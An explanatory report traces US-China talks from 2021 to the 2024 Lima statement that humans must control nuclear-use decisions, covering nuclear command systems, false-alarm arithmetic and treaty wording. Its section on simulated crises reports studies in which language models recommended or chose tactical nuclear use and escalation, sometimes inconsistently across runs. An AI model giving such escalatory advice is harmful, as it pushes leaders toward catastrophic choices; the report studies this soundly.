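# US-China talks on AI safety since the 2024 Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

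## AI in nuclear command and control, and how governments talk about it

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of this work, and military planners expect it to do more. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published this affirmation, the Lima statement, in its own account of the meeting, but neither leader signed an agreement. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while much of specialists' concern about AI relates to earlier steps, such as detecting an attack.

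American officials refer to nuclear command, control and communications as NC3. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites an estimate of more than 200 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of the American equipment dates from the Cold War. China's network is far simpler and has no such hardware to retrofit, so China can adopt new technology faster.

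### From warning to order

Nuclear command and control begins with early warning. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, ground radars track objects in flight, and aircraft fill gaps in coverage. Software raises an alert when the signals exceed preset thresholds, although under American practice at least two independent kinds of sensor must first detect the threat. Early-warning systems have long used simple AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that identify a missile launch and its path and send the result to human operators for validation. A newer tool called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture for the American-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

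In the next stage, assessment, computers calculate where each missile is heading and when it will arrive, while analysts check the alert against intelligence and other sensors to judge whether it is genuine. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, could combine this information faster and help tell warheads from decoys.

Staff then advise the leader. Command centres already use software that lays out options and their consequences, and a more capable system could propose courses of action within moments and revise the target list as new intelligence arrives. In the United States, the president alone makes the decision. Software then helps compose an authenticated message, which travels by several routes so that at least one survives an attack. Very-low-frequency radio reaches submerged submarines, and relay aircraft replace command posts that the enemy has destroyed.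 AI could find working paths through a jammed or damaged network.

It is hard to tell how far recent AI has entered this chain because so much of the chain is secret. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration of the most advanced systems has begun. Part of their evidence is that the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US government's nuclear laboratories, but that work is research and not closely tied to warning or command. Military testimony is stronger evidence. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that it will use AI to speed up human decision-making, whereas the government's 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention AI directly.

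Many of these sensors and communication links also serve conventional forces, so AI that a military installs for conventional operations can end up informing a nuclear decision without anyone having chosen to use it for that purpose.

### False alarms, trust and time

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, signalled that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command centre, suspected an error. Instead of passing the warning up the chain of command, he waited for corroborating evidence, which never arrived. The satellites had detected sunlight on high-altitude clouds. Dan Smith of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quoted by Asianet Newsable, says Petrov's superiors might have decided to retaliate, but that this is not certain. Popular accounts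 often go further and credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war.

Some arithmetic explains why Petrov's suspicion was reasonable, and why it would remain reasonable with a much better machine. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a warning system observes 1,000 harmless events a year, such as reflections and space launches, and mistakes 0.1% of them for an attack. That gives 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false alarm a year. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 10,000 and that the system would never miss one. The probability that a given alarm is real is then

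0.0001 ÷ (1 + 0.0001), or about 1 in 10,000.

Even if a warning system classified 99.9% of harmless events correctly, almost all of its alarms would be false, because real attacks are far rarer than harmless events such as clouds.

If an alarm requires two sensors to agree, and each has the same error rate and errs independently, both will mistake the same harmless event only once in a million cases. False alarms then fall to one in a thousand years, and about one alarm in eleven is real. These figures depend on the errors being independent. If a common fault makes the second sensor err in a tenth of the cases in which the first one does, a false alarm comes every ten years and the chance that an alarm is real drops to about 1 in 1,000. A single AI program that merges both data streams into one verdict could introduce such a fault.

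AI may still be useful in early warning. Saltini and colleagues expect it to reduce false alarms by comparing sources faster than people can, and on the figures above, a tenfold fall in the error rate would mean a tenfold fall in false alarms. But fewer false alarms may come with more missed attacks. SIPRI lists both among the risks of relying more heavily on AI, and moving a threshold to reduce one usually increases the other.

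Officers may also trust a program too much. An officer who has watched a program judge 999 events in 1,000 correctly has good reason to believe it the next time, even though the calculation above shows that he should doubt it then. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes a related concern in conventional warfare, that when AI helps to select targets, the volume of data may leave people without the time or autonomy to assess its recommendations. Any claim that officers in a nuclear command centre would behave the same way is an inference. They are trained to be sceptical, but they have only minutes to decide.

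AI could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. Faster detection and analysis might give them more time to think, but SIPRI (2025) warns that decision-support systems could push political and military leaders to react more quickly, raising the risk of miscalculation. The outcome depends not only on the technology but also on whether commanders use the time they save to deliberate or to act sooner. A commander who believes the other side has chosen to act quickly will find it hard to justify taking more time.

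### Language models in simulated crises

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, would most plausibly be used in nuclear command and control to give advice, and researchers have begun to test what they recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, over 21 games and a total of 329 turns. Both players moved at the same time. Each turn, they assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

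Tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games, and 76% of games escalated to the threat of strategic strikes. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, but the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of them, the model had chosen a less severe action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the top of the scale.

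The rules of Payne's game may help explain the headline figure. The player who chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and enough territory won the game, so a model that tried to win had good reason to escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives grounds for suspecting that this matters. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, simulated a border crisis between nuclear-armed states and let the models set their own aims and describe their own moves. The models found ways to defuse the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts gave that side the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they do not know which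 difference from Payne's design produced the contrast.

A much larger test points to more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend actions in 151 written scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis. The team varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of the escalation answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. The models' country of origin explained little of the variation, since GLM, which chose threats or use most often, and ERNIE, which did so least often, are both Chinese.

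The gap between 95% and 2% is partly due to how nuclear use was counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game, and a single nuclear strike was enough for the whole game to count. If each choice independently carried a 2% chance of a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include one. The rest of the gap must come from differences in models, rules and scenarios.

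In the benchmark, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency may be the more troubling result for a leader who wants advice, because a leader in a crisis would probably see only one run.

These studies share a limit that more runs cannot fix. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models produce data about models, and little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. None of the three experiments included a person who received the machine's advice and had to accept or reject it, which is the situation military planners envisage.

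### Who decides, and who informs the decision

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Governments make a similar distinction. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network (2025), a security think tank, finds that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France implicitly agree that people must ultimately make such decisions, and that all five plan to have AI support those people.

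In its plainest sense, human control means that a person, not a machine, makes the decision, but it is hard to say which decision that is. If only the launch order counts, a president who gives it meets the requirement even if software detected the attack, judged it genuine and drew up the only options on the screen. Mishra and Reiner quote a broader 2025 commitment by US Strategic Command to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which would include warning and assessment. According to SIPRI, however, states and experts still lack a shared understanding of "human in the loop" and "human control", and that holds back work on common standards.

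In 1983, Petrov had no authority to launch anything; his job was to decide whether a warning was worth passing on. If a program had done that job and forwarded the alarm, human leaders would still have decided whether to retaliate, which would have satisfied a rule that covered only the launch decision.

### The settings in which governments talk

These questions can come up in several types of meeting, and the type determines what a meeting can achieve. In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, serving officials speak for their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials take part in a private capacity alongside outside experts. Track 2 talks are unofficial and involve scholars, scientists, former officials or company staff who represent no government.

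Only official talks can commit a state, but their participants also have the most to hide, since the performance of a warning system is among the things a nuclear power least wants a rival to know. Scientists at an unofficial meeting can work through a false-alarm calculation with invented numbers and reveal no secrets, but they cannot promise that anyone at home will act on the answer. Track 1.5 talks are meant to combine some of the advantages of each, because an official can hear an idea and test a reply without binding the government.

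After an official meeting, each side usually issues a readout, its own published account of what happened. The other side need not have agreed to the text, so the two readouts may differ in emphasis, and one may omit a point that matters to the other government. The Lima statement is significant partly because it appears in both governments' readouts.

Talks may also produce confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notifications or hotlines that reduce the danger of misreading intentions without limiting any weapons. For example, if one country gives the other advance notice of a missile test, the other's analysts already know what the launch is when satellites detect the engine's heat.

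## How the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons and AI came about, 2021 to 2024

The idea of a joint American-Chinese pledge began in Washington more than three years before the Lima meeting. In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise the government, urged the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to declare the same. The recommendation appeared in the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The declaration would have changed little in American policy, which already required the president's explicit authorisation, but the commission hoped it would reassure other governments.

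The commission admitted that nobody could verify such a pledge. It still expected some benefit, because a government that believes its rivals have not automated their launch orders has less reason to automate its own. The chapter calls this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", which is not quite right, and the difference determines whether an unverifiable promise is worth anything. Suppose that each of two governments values mutual restraint at 3 points, mutual automation at 1, and being the only one to hold back at 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, automating alone is worth the most, say 4, so each government automates whatever it expects the other to do, and promises make no difference. But an automated system might start a war by accident, which also endangers the government that owns it. If that risk reduces the value of automating alone to 2, a government does better to hold back whenever it thinks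 its rival is more likely than not to do the same. In this second case, which fits the commission's reasoning, a promise that raises that expectation can help even without inspections.

In a footnote, the commission conceded that some leaders might trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order, and that a political agreement would probably not change their minds. It also noted that China had resisted a regular dialogue on strategic weapons for nearly a decade. But Chinese experts had recently joined several unofficial meetings on military AI safety, which the commission took as a possible sign that Beijing wanted official talks.

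### The Western commitment of 2022

The Biden administration acted on the recommendation in 2022. On 29 July, France, Britain and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three countries promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In October, the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the administration's main statement of nuclear policy, made nearly the same promise for the United States alone.

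The 2022 wording was broader than the commission's proposal because it also required human involvement in "informing" the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission wanted humans to authorise nuclear use, and it favoured AI assistance in detecting launches and cross-checking sensors. US Strategic Command repeated the broader standard in 2025.

The wording could also be politically awkward for China to endorse. The working paper condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric", while the Nuclear Posture Review called the Chinese and Russian nuclear programmes major and growing threats. A Chinese official who endorsed the sentence would have been adopting the language of three Western governments at odds with Russia, China's closest major partner. This may have influenced Beijing. That is an inference, but an American participant later gave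 it some support (see the events of 2024 below).

### The Political Declaration loses its nuclear clause

The State Department then sought support from a larger group of countries. At a summit on military AI in The Hague on 16 February 2023, it released the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the guidelines apply to everything from payroll software to weapons. Governments that endorse them agree to test their systems rigorously, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The February draft also repeated the 2022 sentence on human control of nuclear decisions almost word for word. No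 other country publicly signed that draft, according to Depp (2024) in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*.

The United States relaunched the declaration in November 2023 without the nuclear sentence. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said at the United Nations on 13 November that many governments had welcomed the sentence, but that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". She said Washington had removed the sentence so that it would not become a "stumbling block". Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) reported that 45 countries besides the United States backed the declaration by the middle of that month.

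Jenkins did not say which governments had objected. Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, attributes the removal to signatories that did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. *Too Much Too Soon*, an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, instead treats the removal as a sign that China was not alone in hesitating over the commitment, although it notes that who objected, and why, is unclear. Depp's explanation seems more likely, because most of the signatories have no nuclear weapons and so no launch procedures of their own to protect. If he is right, the removal reveals little about China's view of human control.

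China endorsed neither version. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Breaking Defense that Beijing wanted to counterbalance American efforts to set standards for military AI. He added that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically charged.

### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Four days earlier, the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. But Breaking Defense saw no sign that either government would accept a binding restriction, and Matt Murray, the US ambassador to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, told reporters before the summit that he did not expect an agreement on AI.

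The two leaders agreed to hold talks, and Biden announced that experts from both countries would discuss "risk and safety issues" associated with AI. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), issued the following May, both leaders had noted the need to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. Neither Biden's remarks on AI nor the American readout linked AI to nuclear weapons. The New York Times, as quoted by Lawfare, reported that the governments had not set up formal discussions on AI in nuclear command. Biden's aides said that his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

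Lawfare suggests several reasons why a nuclear pledge was premature. American and Chinese officials had apparently held few direct conversations about military AI. The United States had already made the commitment on its own, so it had no concession to offer in return. Chinese officials may also have valued the idea less because it came from a rival, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. These are conjectures about Beijing's thinking, and events the following year cast doubt on the last two, since China agreed even though the proposal was still American and the United States was still repeating its existing policy. Of these obstacles, only the shortage of prior conversation had clearly eased.

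### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The promised meeting of experts took place in Geneva six months after Woodside. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to the Chinese readout that the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

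A second *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), which the White House published after the meeting, lists the agencies involved. The Americans came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. China sent officials from its ministries of foreign affairs, science and industry, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry, so the people who run nuclear command apparently did not attend, though diplomats could still raise the subject.

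At the first meeting, the Americans raised China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese objected to "restrictions and pressure" from Washington, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The Chinese delegation also wanted to discuss AI's benefits. *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from the state broadcaster CGTN, covers both AI's risks and ways of promoting its social and economic development. Both governments nevertheless called the exchange constructive.

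The two governments issued separate readouts and no joint statement, which neither seems to have sought. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, describes a meeting of mid-level officials that was not meant to produce substantive results. Chhabra later said the United States wanted to exchange views and keep a channel open in case the two governments needed it. Zhao's account of Chinese motives in the South China Morning Post (2024) is compatible with similarly modest aims. He thought Beijing wanted insight into American thinking, influence over international rules and a reputation as a responsible power. China could pursue all of these by attending, without signing anything.

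It is not certain that Beijing rejected the nuclear pledge at Geneva, though some coverage implied that it did. On 24 June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Chhabra had disclosed the rejection at a conference in Washington. In the words it quotes, however, he only sets out the American position and says that "all countries around the world should sign up to that". The rejection appears only in the newspaper's paraphrase. China clearly had not accepted the pledge by then, but its officials could have refused outright, asked for different wording or declined to answer.

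At the same conference, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit the growth of its nuclear arsenal but might be willing to talk about other nuclear matters, including AI in command and control, a distinction that later events bore out.

The Geneva delegations never held a second round. Sullivan later wrote that they had identified important risks that needed further work, but he does not explain why the work stopped. One likely reason is a disagreement over the agenda. China had complained about American technology restrictions, and Chhabra said publicly in June that these were not up for negotiation in the AI talks. Beijing was also willing to interrupt talks over other disputes. In July it suspended separate arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. After Biden withdrew from the presidential race later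 that month, Chinese officials also had reason to wait for his successor. None of this proves why the talks lapsed, and Sullivan and Wang stayed in contact.

### Beijing and Seoul, August and September 2024

Sullivan met Wang and Xi in Beijing in late August, less than three months before Lima. The trip would have been a natural occasion to discuss the nuclear sentence. He does not mention it in his later account of the negotiation, and timing is the only evidence that it produced the breakthrough.

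Two weeks later, there was no visible sign that the visit had brought the governments closer. On 9 and 10 September, South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. About 60 of the roughly 100 countries present endorsed its closing document, the Blueprint for Action. China attended but did not endorse it, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) and Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons* reported.

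The Blueprint dealt with military AI in general, not just nuclear weapons as those headlines implied, and a government could refuse it for many reasons. Its nuclear clause repeated the Western formula of 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the clause called for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States endorsed the Blueprint, as did Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state with close ties to China. Zhao's earlier remarks suggest that China may also have objected to the word "responsible" in the summit's title. The refusal therefore does not show that China opposed human control over the launch decision itself.

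In October, the Biden administration restated its own position in a national security memorandum on AI. The memorandum forbade using AI to bypass existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons, according to *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024).

### Lima, 16 November 2024

Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents at Xi's hotel in Lima, during an Asia-Pacific summit. According to the American readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never said this before.

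The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records Sullivan discussing the result with reporters that day. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. The longer-term danger he described was that two nuclear powers that lead the world in AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He said the governments had to "start somewhere", and he called the result nuclear risk reduction rather than arms control because it concerned mistakes and miscalculation and set no limits on weapons.

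A reporter asked how Beijing had gone from refusing in Seoul to agreeing in Lima. Sullivan said he could not speak for Chinese decision-making. Another reporter remarked that the two sides had obviously negotiated the text in advance and asked whether China's position had changed. Sullivan did not dispute the premise. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he answered, and left the reporters to "fill in the gaps".

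At the same meeting, Xi objected to American export controls on advanced chips, and Biden defended them. Sullivan reported no change in either man's position, so there is no visible sign that the United States made a concession on technology in exchange for the statement on nuclear weapons.

Sullivan gave a fuller account fourteen months later in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He writes that the single sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so the effort had begun by the time of the Woodside summit. He recalls two obstacles: Chinese officials were inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral agreement would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

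### Why Beijing agreed

China's leaders have not explained in detail why they agreed to the pledge, and the fullest account by a participant comes from the American side, so every explanation of Beijing's motives is partly inference. A good explanation should account for why China agreed in November 2024, after not making the pledge at Woodside in 2023 and declining the Seoul text in September 2024.

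China gave up very little by agreeing to the sentence, which limits no weapons and provides for no inspections. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) had found six months before Lima that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty already broadly agreed on human oversight. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, had told Breaking Defense before Woodside that such a pledge was "low-hanging fruit" that even "the craziest dictator" could probably accept.

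But if China had considered only what it would have to give up, it could have agreed in 2023. Sullivan rejects Wang's phrase and insists that with Beijing there is "no such thing as low-hanging fruit". As one of the negotiators, he has an interest in making the agreement sound hard to reach, but a statement that required little of China militarily could still have caused diplomatic problems, such as friction with Russia.

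The diplomatic cost probably fell when the wording and the setting changed. The table compares the successive texts.

| Date | Text | What humans must control | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Commission's recommendation | Authorisation of nuclear use | An advisory body to the US government |
| July 2022 | Non-Proliferation Treaty working paper | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | United States, Britain, France |
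| February 2023 | Draft Political Declaration | The same | United States alone |
| November 2023 | Final Political Declaration | No nuclear clause | United States and some 45 others |
| September 2024 | Seoul Blueprint for Action | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | About 60 states, not China |
| November 2024 | Lima statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China |

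The Lima sentence went back to something close to the commission's narrow idea and dropped the words about informing and executing. China may therefore have changed its position much less than the reporters in Lima supposed. In Seoul it declined a broad text that Western governments had drafted, and two months later in Lima it accepted a narrower one that it had negotiated itself. The difference between the texts is the simplest explanation for the two decisions. However, it is not known when the shorter wording first appeared. If American negotiators had already offered it at Woodside, the wording would not explain the delay.

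A bilateral text may also have caused less trouble with Moscow. In December 2024, the month after the Lima statement, Russia said in a submission to the United Nations that it considered human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint. But according to the Arms Control Association's summary, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Russia thus objected at least partly to Western vocabulary, which the Lima statement avoided.

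Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has declared that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. A country that plans only to retaliate can, in principle, wait until it is certain it has been attacked, so it has less need of a machine that decides within minutes. On this reasoning, keeping humans in control requires almost no change to existing Chinese doctrine.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a country that will only strike second has to be able to strike after its leaders are dead, which is when automation is most tempting. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", for this purpose. The Washington Times describes it as able to launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are killed or incapacitated. The newspaper also cites concerns in Chinese military writings that AI could weaken China's nuclear forces, and testimony to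 Congress that AI could help an enemy find mobile missiles and submarines. A government with such fears might prefer not to rule out automation. In any case, the no-first-use policy was sixty years old in 2024, so it cannot explain why China agreed that November, though it may have made the sentence easier to defend in Beijing.

Biden's approaching departure may help explain why China agreed to the statement. By the time of the Lima meeting, Donald Trump had won the election and Biden had about nine weeks left in office, too little time to realistically use the statement to press China for inspections or a new round of talks. When a reporter asked whether Trump's team had promised to carry the agreement forward, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not." China could therefore take credit for the statement with little risk of further US demands. The dates fit this explanation well. Lima was also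 the last chance for either leader to show a result from four years of dealings with the other.

Biden's departure cannot explain why China entered the negotiation, which began while he was still running for re-election. An outgoing president also has less to offer in return for a favour. Xi may have meant the statement partly to show Trump what the two countries had already settled. There is no direct evidence of this, and Sullivan said that Biden carried no private messages between Xi and the president-elect.

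Sullivan attributes the statement to long, persistent negotiation by the United States. Part of his account has independent support. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that he and Wang would continue their conversation, and in June 2024 Chhabra was still publicly calling for all countries to join the pledge. Persistence kept the proposal on the agenda until the conditions for agreement existed. But it cannot have been enough alone, because the United States had also sought a regular strategic dialogue with China for many years and, by the Defense Department's account in 2022, had made little progress.

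The strategic dialogue Washington wanted would have required Chinese officials to discuss their growing arsenal, which Campbell said they avoided. The Lima pledge let them say something about nuclear weapons without revealing anything about China's own. Beijing probably agreed more because of this, the narrower wording and the deadline of a final summit than because it had changed its mind about AI, though an account from a Chinese negotiator could show otherwise.

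## What the 2024 statement commits the two countries to

The Lima statement is one sentence in a short passage on AI, which the two governments published in three English versions. The White House's version is in its *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs first published a shorter version in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). About three and a half hours later, the ministry's spokesperson issued a fuller text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

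| Subject | American readout | First Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Benefits of AI | "promote AI for good for all" | "promote AI for good for all" | "promote AI for good and for all" |
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | "stressed the need to maintain human control" | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" |
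| Military AI | "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" |

All three versions use the phrase "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but the surrounding wording varies more. The first Chinese readout omits some clauses, which looks like editing rather than disagreement, because the ministry's spokesperson listed those clauses among the meeting's "common understandings". In doing so, the ministry accepted the word "responsible", which Tong Zhao had said Beijing considers politically charged.

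The connection to AI comes from the text around the three nuclear clauses, none of which mentions AI. In Han and Yang's (2024) Chinese-language account for Xinhua, the state news agency, the nuclear clause ends a sentence about AI governance. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), an English brief from Xinhua, makes the link explicit by adding that humans should have control "instead of AI".

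### Legal standing

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the pledge would appear "as an agreement in our readout", according to the White House transcript. The published wording is weaker. The presidents "affirmed the need" to maintain human control, which expresses a shared view of what should happen. In the Western working paper of 2022, by contrast, each government made a promise about its own conduct. Nobody signed a text in Lima, so either country can abandon the statement without withdrawing from anything, and a new president can stop repeating it.

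The readouts do not define "human control" or "decision", and they contain no provision for inspections or procedure for complaints. They also make nobody responsible for continuing the work. Both readouts list channels that the presidents wanted to keep open, including military and financial ones, but neither list includes AI, and neither readout announces a second round of the Geneva talks. Sullivan said he was not predicting further steps. He said responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards them, but whether China did so "will be up to them".

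The word "maintain" makes the statement even easier to honour. It implies that humans already control the decision to use nuclear weapons in both countries, so each government can comply without changing anything. Each gives up the option of automating the decision later.

### What the words cover

The statement plainly rules out a machine that detects an attack and launches missiles without a human decision. The nuclear clause does not mention AI, so it covers a simple automatic trigger as well as a system that learns from data. Xinhua's added words, however, would narrow it to AI.

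The presidents did not specify whether a person must decide to use nuclear weapons after an attack has begun, knowing what has happened. A leader who switched on a system like the Soviet Perimeter during a crisis could therefore claim to have made that decision himself, in advance.

The sentence leaves out the earlier steps, such as warning and assessment. A program may also recommend a response and select targets for war plans that staff prepare years in advance.

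The sentence on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons also doesn't cover conventional weapons. Suppose AI directs a conventional strike that destroys a radar built to warn of nuclear attack. The country that lost the radar might think the strike was the start of a nuclear war, even though nobody had decided to use a nuclear weapon. Only the clause on prudent and responsible military AI applies here, and it sets no standard that a commander could clearly break.

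The same gap appears in a program that ranks response options for a leader. In an invented example, the program receives an alert and estimates a 90% chance that the attack is real. It then compares the expected loss from waiting for confirmation with the expected loss from launching at once. If the attack is real, waiting leads to a loss of 100, because the attack would destroy part of the country's forces, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.9 × 100 = 90. Launching at once avoids that loss but starts a nuclear war if the alarm is false. If the designers set the loss from that mistake at 10,000, the expected loss from launching is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, and the program ranks waiting first. If they set it at 300, the expected loss from launching is 30, and the program ranks launching first.

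The leader reads the list and chooses the first option. Because a person made the decision, the program satisfies the wording of the Lima statement whichever number its designers used. But the recommendation depended on that number, which an engineer may have chosen years earlier and the leader may never have seen. The leader could ask about it with an hour to decide, but probably not with only a few minutes.

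The Western formula of 2022 would cover this program, because ranking the options is part of "informing" the decision. But the formula has its own weakness, since an officer who glanced at the ranking and passed it on might count as involved.

### How much an unenforceable pledge is worth

Those who consider such a pledge symbolic say it changes little, a view reflected in Joe Wang's remark about "low-hanging fruit". The Trump administration has since shown impatience with diplomatic texts more generally. According to the automatically generated transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate said that nuclear disarmament did not lack "conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and that the obstacle was China and Russia's failure to engage in meaningful arms control. The delegate was not discussing the Lima statement, but the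 criticism fits it because it limits no weapons.

Sullivan presented the sentence as a foundation for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety, and said it was "not the end of the line". Nover called it "a big victory" for Biden. The statement may also have contributed to a norm, meaning a standard that other governments cite and that a state finds awkward to break. The best evidence for this came a year later, when the UN General Assembly took note of the American-Chinese affirmation and urged "other similar explicit declarations" in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, an RSIS analysis by Mennesson and Harjani (2026), treats the statement as part of the growing awareness that preceded the resolution.

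Much of the disagreement comes down to whether a cheap promise tells the other government anything. Suppose an American analyst puts the chance that China intends to automate its launch decision at 10%. If a government with that intention would make the promise as readily as any other, the promise carries no information and the estimate stays at 10%. If such a government would be only half as likely to make it, the estimate falls to

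0.05 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05), or about 5%.

The promise is therefore evidence of a government's intentions only if it is harder to make for a government that means to break it. Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, but that does not show the promise was harder for an insincere government to make. The obstacles he recalls, suspicion of American proposals and friction with Russia, would have held back a sincere government just as much.

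### Whether anyone could verify human control

Inspections could in principle supply the missing information, but human control is unusually hard to inspect. Satellites can photograph missile silos, which take a long time to build. But a program that launches missiles without human approval may run on the same computers as one that requires it, and technicians could swap the two after the inspectors left.

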